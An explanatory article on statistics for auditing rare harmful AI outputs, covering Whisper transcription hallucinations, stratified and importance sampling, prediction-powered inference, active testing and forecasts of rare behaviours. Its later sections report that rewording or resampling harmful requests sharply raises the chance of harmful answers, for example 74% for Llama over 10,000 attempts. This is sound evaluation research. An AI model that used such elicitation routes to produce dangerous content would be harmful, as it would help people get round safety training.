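In the Whisper study, about 45 transcripts in 10,000 were potentially harmful, so $p$ is 0.45%. Someone who reads 100 transcripts chosen at random has a 64% chance of seeing no harmful ones. They would have to read 665 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, or about 1,330 if they recognise only half of the harmful transcripts they read.

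If reviewers find no harmful case in $n$ outputs, the rule of three says that the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about -3.) Finding no harmful case in 300 outputs is therefore compatible with a rate of 1%. The rule is slightly too cautious for very small samples. For the 25 medical notes without a major omission, it gives 12%, while the exact figure is 11%.

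Measuring a rate takes many more reviews than finding one case. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true rate, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for uniform sampling. With 665 reviews, it is 0.26 percentage points, more than half of the 0.45% rate. Reducing the standard error to a fifth of the rate takes about 5,500 reviews.

These calculations assume the reviews are independent. Sentences from one recording share a speaker, a microphone and a topic, so reviewers learn less from 665 sentences from five interviews than from 665 sentences from different recordings.

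### Dividing the reviews among risk groups

Reviewers can choose better samples if they know where errors are likely. In a hypothetical example, a company has 10,000 transcribed clips and time to review 500. Of the 1,000 clips with long pauses, 4% have harmful transcripts, compared with 0.1% of the other 9,000. In total, 49 transcripts are harmful, or 0.49%. A uniform random sample of 500 would contain about 2.5 harmful transcripts on average, with a 9% chance of containing none. The standard error of the estimated rate would be 0.31 percentage points.

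If the company instead reviews 204 clips with long pauses and 296 others, it finds about 8.5 harmful transcripts. That is 1.7% of the 500 reviews, more than three times the true rate, because the sample has too many clips with pauses. The correction is to divide each reviewed case by its inclusion probability $\pi_i$, the chance that output $i$ had of being selected:

$$\hat{H} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

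Here $N$ is the number of outputs, $S$ is the set that people reviewed, and $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this estimator in 1952. Output $i$ enters the sum with probability $\pi_i$ and adds $y_i/\pi_i$ when it does, so on average it adds $y_i$. However the auditor divides the reviews, the estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated samples.

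In the example, a clip with long pauses has an inclusion probability of 204/1,000, so each harmful transcript from that group counts as 4.9. Any other clip has an inclusion probability of 296/9,000, so each harmful transcript counts as 30.4. If reviewers find eight harmful transcripts among the clips with long pauses and none elsewhere, the estimate is 39 in 10,000, or 0.39%.

The split of 204 and 296 comes from a rule named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, which gives the smallest standard error for a fixed number of reviews:

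$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h\sigma_h}{\sum_j N_j\sigma_j}$$

Group $h$ has $N_h$ outputs and receives $n_h$ of the $n$ reviews. Its standard deviation $\sigma_h$ measures how much $y$ varies within the group, and for a yes-or-no judgement it is $\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, where $p_h$ is the group's harmful share. The product $N_h\sigma_h$ is 196 for the clips with pauses and 284 for the others, so the reviews should follow the ratio of 196 to 284. Other splits give these results:

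| Reviews of clips with long pauses | Reviews of other clips | Harmful transcripts found, on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 450 | 2.5 | 0.31 points |
| 204 | 296 | 8.5 | 0.21 points |
| 250 | 250 | 10.3 | 0.22 points |
| 450 | 50 | 18.1 | 0.41 points |
| 491 | 9 | 19.6 | 0.95 points |

Uniform sampling would need about 1,060 reviews to match the standard error of 0.21 points. Splitting the reviews in proportion to group size, as in the first row, is barely better than uniform sampling here. Finding errors and estimating their rate are also different goals. A company that wants to correct as many harmful transcripts as possible should use nearly all its reviews on the clips with pauses, but this will give it a poor estimate of the overall rate.

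Neyman's rule requires the rates that the audit is meant to measure, so an auditor has to guess them from an earlier audit or a small pilot. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but not biased. If pauses made no difference and both groups had a rate of 0.49%, the 204–296 split would have a standard error of 0.37 points, larger than with uniform sampling.

The best split can also change when $y$ is a severity grade instead of a yes or no. Suppose the harmful transcripts in the larger group are ten times as severe as those from clips with long pauses. The rule then assigns 468 reviews to the larger group and only 32 to the clips with pauses, even though harmful transcripts are 40 times as common among the clips with pauses.

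### Where risk groups come from, and how they fail

Long pauses are a less reliable sign of hallucination in real speech than in this example. In Koenecke and colleagues' interviews, segments with hallucinations had only slightly more silence than the others. The link is much stronger when the gap in speech is very long. Barański and colleagues added non-speech sound to clips of speech and detected hallucinations in 0.3% of the results when they added one second, and in 44.5% when they added 30 seconds.

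The accuracy of a pause group also depends on the software that finds the pauses. In another test, Barański and colleagues removed everything that a voice detector classified as non-speech before running Whisper. The share of clips with detected hallucinations fell from 21.3% to 0.2% with the Silero detector, but only to 12.5% with WebRTC. An auditor who sorted clips with WebRTC would probably put many risky ones in the wrong group.

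For translation, low-resource languages are an obvious risk group, but the risk varies widely among them. A few languages accounted for much of the hallucination in Meta's M2M models, so grouping all low-resource languages together would mix very bad cases with fairly good ones. The risky languages also differ from model to model, as the opposite results for Chinese showed.

Vision-language models are very prone to errors on altered versions of familiar images, but someone has to look at a picture to know that the dog in it has five legs. Software could instead select every answer that gives the familiar number, such as four legs for a dog, for review, but nearly all of those answers would be correct for ordinary photographs.

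Lists of known hallucinated phrases are easy to apply. Barański and colleagues built theirs from phrases that Whisper produced more than four times from non-speech audio and that are improbable in ordinary English. The second condition excludes "thank you", Whisper's most common hallucination, because people say it often.

Zolkepli tested a longer list on 4,421 real clips with no speech. Whisper large-v3 and turbo wrote words for every clip. Exact matches with the list made up 53.6% of large-v3's outputs and 72.1% of turbo's. But roughly 18% to 22% of the outputs for speech clips from the same collection also matched, and some of those may be correct transcripts. A match is therefore strong evidence of an error only when the clip is known to contain no speech. Even for those clips, the list would miss 46% of large-v3's invented outputs.

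Using the same list to remove errors and to count them is particularly risky. When Barański and colleagues deleted loops and listed phrases from Whisper's transcripts, the rate of detected hallucinations fell to 0%, because their detector checked only for those. The transcripts still contained errors. On clips where the added sounds didn't overlap the speech, the word error rate was 17.1%, and it fell to 6.5% when non-speech was also removed with Silero.

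Disagreement between runs helps find errors that vary, but an error that recurs every time ends up in the low-risk group. Comparing different models has a similar weakness because they share many errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find shared errors among claims that two models had both accepted. It ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82% of the time on familiar datasets and 64% to 66% of the time on new ones.

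A risk group may also stop predicting errors when the model changes. Zolkepli collected clips on which large-v3 had looped and found that turbo looped on only 17.2% of them.

### Test sets that leave out the failures

No way of dividing reviews can reveal errors on recordings that aren't in the collection. Zolkepli ran large-v3 on clips from several public speech and sound collections and counted a failure if the model repeated a token at least six times in a row or wrote words where a voice detector found no speech. The last column is calculated from these counts:

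| Collection | Material | Failures per 8,000 clips | Random reviews needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | YouTube clips with heavy background noise | 4,376 (54.7%) | 4 |
| AMI | Meetings recorded with distant microphones | 235 (2.9%) | About 100 |
| GigaSpeech | Podcasts and YouTube, cut to the speech | 33 (0.41%) | About 725 |
| VoxPopuli | Parliamentary speeches | 4 (0.05%) | About 6,000 |
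| People's Speech, clean part | Curated read speech | 1 (0.01%) | About 24,000 |

AudioSet and GigaSpeech both draw on online video, but GigaSpeech's developers cut its recordings into segments that contain speech. Zolkepli concludes that the failures are in the parts this cutting removes. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a model can hardly write words where there is no speech if every clip contains speech, and the count leaves out sentences that a model invents in the middle of real speech. AudioSet is also noisier than GigaSpeech.

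A company that tests a speech recogniser on GigaSpeech and then runs it on unedited recordings will expect far too few failures, because GigaSpeech leaves out the gaps between sentences. Those gaps had an inclusion probability of zero. The Horvitz–Thompson formula can't correct for that, since it can give extra weight only to outputs that someone could have reviewed.

### Giving every output some chance

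Reviewing only the groups that look risky has the same problem. Those groups are defined by errors people already know about, but a new kind of error may appear anywhere. An auditor who reviewed only clips with long pauses would learn nothing about text the model invents after continuous speech.

A tiny chance of selection is not much better. With the 491–9 split, the average estimate over all audits is exactly right, but hardly any single audit's estimate is. Each reviewed clip from the larger group stands for 1,000 clips. In 99% of audits, the nine reviews from that group find nothing harmful, and the estimate is typically about 0.4% because it leaves out the group's nine harmful transcripts. In the other 1%, the reviews find one, which adds ten percentage points to the estimate.

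Even the best split has a milder form of this problem. With eight harmful transcripts among the clips with pauses, the estimate is 0.39% if the 296 other reviews find nothing and 0.70% if they find one harmful case, which they do in about a quarter of audits. The estimate is unbiased only if the auditor counts that case at full weight, even if it is severe enough to look like an outlier, because most audits miss such cases.

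A common safeguard is to set aside part of the reviews for uniform sampling. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, build this into the selection by replacing the chance $q_i$ of picking output $i$ next with

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,q_i + \frac{\varepsilon}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of outputs still available and $\varepsilon$ is a small share between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ is 20%, every output has at least a fifth of the chance that it would have under uniform sampling. With 500 reviews of 10,000 clips, no case can then count for more than about 100 clips, compared with 20 under uniform sampling.

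### Adding grades from a model

A model can grade every output cheaply, but its grades may be systematically wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a few human labels with many model predictions without making any assumptions about the model. In the later, adjustable version of their method, the estimated rate of harm is

$$\frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j=1}^{U} g_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}(y_i - \lambda g_i)$$

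The first term is the average model grade $g$ over $U$ outputs that nobody has reviewed. The second is a correction from $L$ outputs that have both a human grade $y$ and a model grade. $\lambda$ sets how much the model grades influence the estimate. If $\lambda$ is 1, the model flags 3% of the unreviewed transcripts, and among 500 reviewed ones it flags 10 and people find 5 harmful, then the estimate is 3% + (5 − 10)/500, or 2%. The human labels alone would give 1%, but the model flagged only 2% of the transcripts that happened to be reviewed, compared with 3% of the rest, and the method adjusts for this difference.

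A model that flags too much inflates the first term and lowers the second by the same amount on average, so its bias cancels as long as the reviewed outputs are a random sample of the same population as the unreviewed ones. The model doesn't have to be accurate, but *PPI++* (2023) points out that with inaccurate predictions, the original method could produce wider margins of error than the human labels alone. It addresses this by choosing $\lambda$ from the data, so that an uninformative model has little influence.

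The number of human labels saved depends on the correlation between human and model grades. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applied the method to comparing translation systems, where each grade is the difference between two systems' scores on the same sentence. When unreviewed sentences far outnumber reviewed ones, the share of labels saved is roughly the squared correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 saves about 25%. Even a negative correlation helps, because the method can reverse the model's grades.

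Gao and colleagues tested the method on six datasets from an annual translation competition. They warn that the usual margins of error may be unreliable for small samples and offer an alternative test that assumes the score differences are symmetric about their average. Neither approach suits samples of rare harm well, because these usually consist of many zeros and a few ones.

The savings are also smaller when harm is rare. If a model flags 80% of harmful transcripts and 1% of harmless ones, the squared correlation between its flags and the truth would be 0.65 if half of all transcripts were harmful. At the invented company's rate of 0.49%, it is only 0.22, because most flagged transcripts are harmless.

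The same flags are more useful for choosing which transcripts to review than for adjusting the results of a uniform sample. In the invented example, the model would flag about 139 of the 10,000 transcripts, and 39 of those would be harmful. By Neyman's rule, the company should review 84 flagged transcripts and 416 others. It would find about 24 harmful ones. Its estimate would have a standard error of 0.17 points, compared with 0.28 points if it used the flags only to adjust a uniform sample of 500.

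*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes another approach to combining a few human labels with many model grades. It treats the model much like an imperfect medical test and describes it by two numbers, the share of failures that it flags (TPR) and the share of good outputs that it flags (FPR). If the model flags a share $q$ of all outputs, simple algebra gives the failure rate:

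$$\theta = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

In the example, $q$ is 1.39%, and the formula gives the correct rate of 0.49%. But if the auditor thought the model wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless transcripts when it actually flagged 1%, the result would be 0.24%, about half the true rate. An estimate of this false-alarm rate from 500 harmless transcripts would typically be off by about 0.4 percentage points, so the formula alone is of little use for very rare failures. The paper's method also uses the human labels directly, and one version estimates the model's accuracy separately for each group of inputs.

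### Letting a model choose what to label

Risk groups treat all their members alike. Active testing, which *Active Testing* (2021) introduced, can instead give each item its own chance of selection. A second model, called the surrogate, predicts how large the tested model's error will be on each item, and items with larger predicted errors are more likely to be labelled. The estimator then gives each labelled item the weight

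$$v = 1 + \frac{N-M}{r-1}\left(\frac{1}{rq} - 1\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of items, $M$ is the number of labels, $r$ is the number of items still unlabelled just before this one is chosen, and $q$ is the chance that it had of being chosen at that step. If every remaining item is equally likely, $q$ is $1/r$, the bracket is zero and the weight is 1. Less likely items get a larger weight, as in the Horvitz–Thompson formula.

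*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation this method needs enough to make it practical for large models. The surrogate model learns from a few examples in its prompt and needs no further training. On tasks such as classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the estimates typically had 25% to 50% less error than estimates from labeling the same number of randomly chosen examples. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a model with 70 billion.

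In one case, active testing did badly because the labels were wrong. Berrada and colleagues looked at the 45 sentences with the largest apparent errors and found that 75% were mislabeled. Active testing selects items on which the tested model and the label seem likely to conflict, so mistakes by human reviewers can have more influence than in a random sample. The researchers also developed a way to estimate the method's error from a single run, but its 95% intervals were somewhat too narrow, containing the true error 88% of the time.

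The method doesn't carry over easily to longer generated answers. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted it in two ways, and neither did better than uniform sampling. The surrogate was often confident about questions on which the tested model was uncertain. Those questions were unlikely to be selected, and when one was, its large weight dominated the estimate.

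They therefore went back to sorting questions into groups. A small model answers each question ten times, and the method sorts the questions into five groups by semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers to a question vary in meaning. It then divides the labels among the groups using an approximation of Neyman's rule. Across four benchmarks, it needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same precision.

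The approximation is deliberately cautious. It adds 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5, so apart from rounding, no group is sampled at more than five-thirds the rate of another. This keeps the weights small and ensures that questions with consistent answers still get many labels, but it also limits the possible savings. On one benchmark, the method still came close to the best division of labels among its groups. Its squared error was 83.7% of that for uniform sampling, compared with 82.8% for the best division and 91.4% for a division by group size.

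Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combine active testing with prediction-powered inference. Because the model's grades already account for part of the variation, their method targets items where those grades are likely to be wrong rather than items with large errors. A poor grader can make the estimate less precise if its grades get too much weight. When human and model grades vary by similar amounts, full weight ($\lambda = 1$) helps only if the correlation between the two estimates is above 0.5, and half weight helps if it is above 0.25.

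Their experiments covered image classification and numerical prediction, not generated text. None of these active-testing studies measured harm at rates below 1%. A reduction of a quarter may therefore be a poor guide to auditing rare harm. A good risk group can halve the number of reviews there, as in the invented example, but a bad one can increase it.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

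If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 outputs, reviewers need to read about 300,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. People can't read that many, so researchers have developed methods that rely on automatic measurement and extrapolation.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a query that produces a safe answer may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. They measure this chance, the elicitation probability, for each query in a test set. From the ten highest values, they forecast how high the probability will be for the worst query in a much larger set. If $p_n$ is the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds, the forecast assumes that

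$$-\log(-\log p_n) = c + d\log n$$

for large $n$, where $c$ and $d$ come from fitting a straight line to the ten values. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then multiplies $-\log p_n$ by 0.75. The forecast is 0.56% for one query in 10,000 and 2.1% for one in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their settings. For safety, forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous mistake. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores.

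The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which may not hold if users change their behaviour or attackers adapt. They also depend heavily on which ten queries score highest. The larger sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the test sets, so forecasts for billions of queries remain untested. In most experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings.

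Estimating the chance of any harmful answer normally means sampling the model many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples by altering the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become more common. They then correct for the change:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

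Here $x_i$ is one of $k$ answers from the altered model, $q$ and $p$ are its probabilities under the altered and original models, and $h$ is 1 if a judge model labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. This works like dividing by the inclusion probability, so an answer that the altered model produces 100 times as often as the original counts for a hundredth as much. The estimates, including those of how often two models hallucinated in response to leading questions, matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

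Rewording a request without changing its meaning could greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For one request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful of 25 rewordings. An audit that tests only one wording of each question can therefore miss most of the risk.

The method needs access to the model's weights. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) also rely on internal activity but leave the model unchanged. They pause generation at several points and group the unfinished answers by how likely each seems to end in the rare event. They copy answers in the more likely groups and drop some of the others. The copies share their group's statistical weight, so the final estimate is unbiased even if the grouping is poor.

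Both methods reduce computation but not the need for human judgement. They estimate how often a judge model would flag the answers, so the judge's mistakes affect the estimates. Angell and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests in one attempt each, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. With 10,000 attempts per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. When harmful answers are this rare, people still need to check a sample of the flagged answers.
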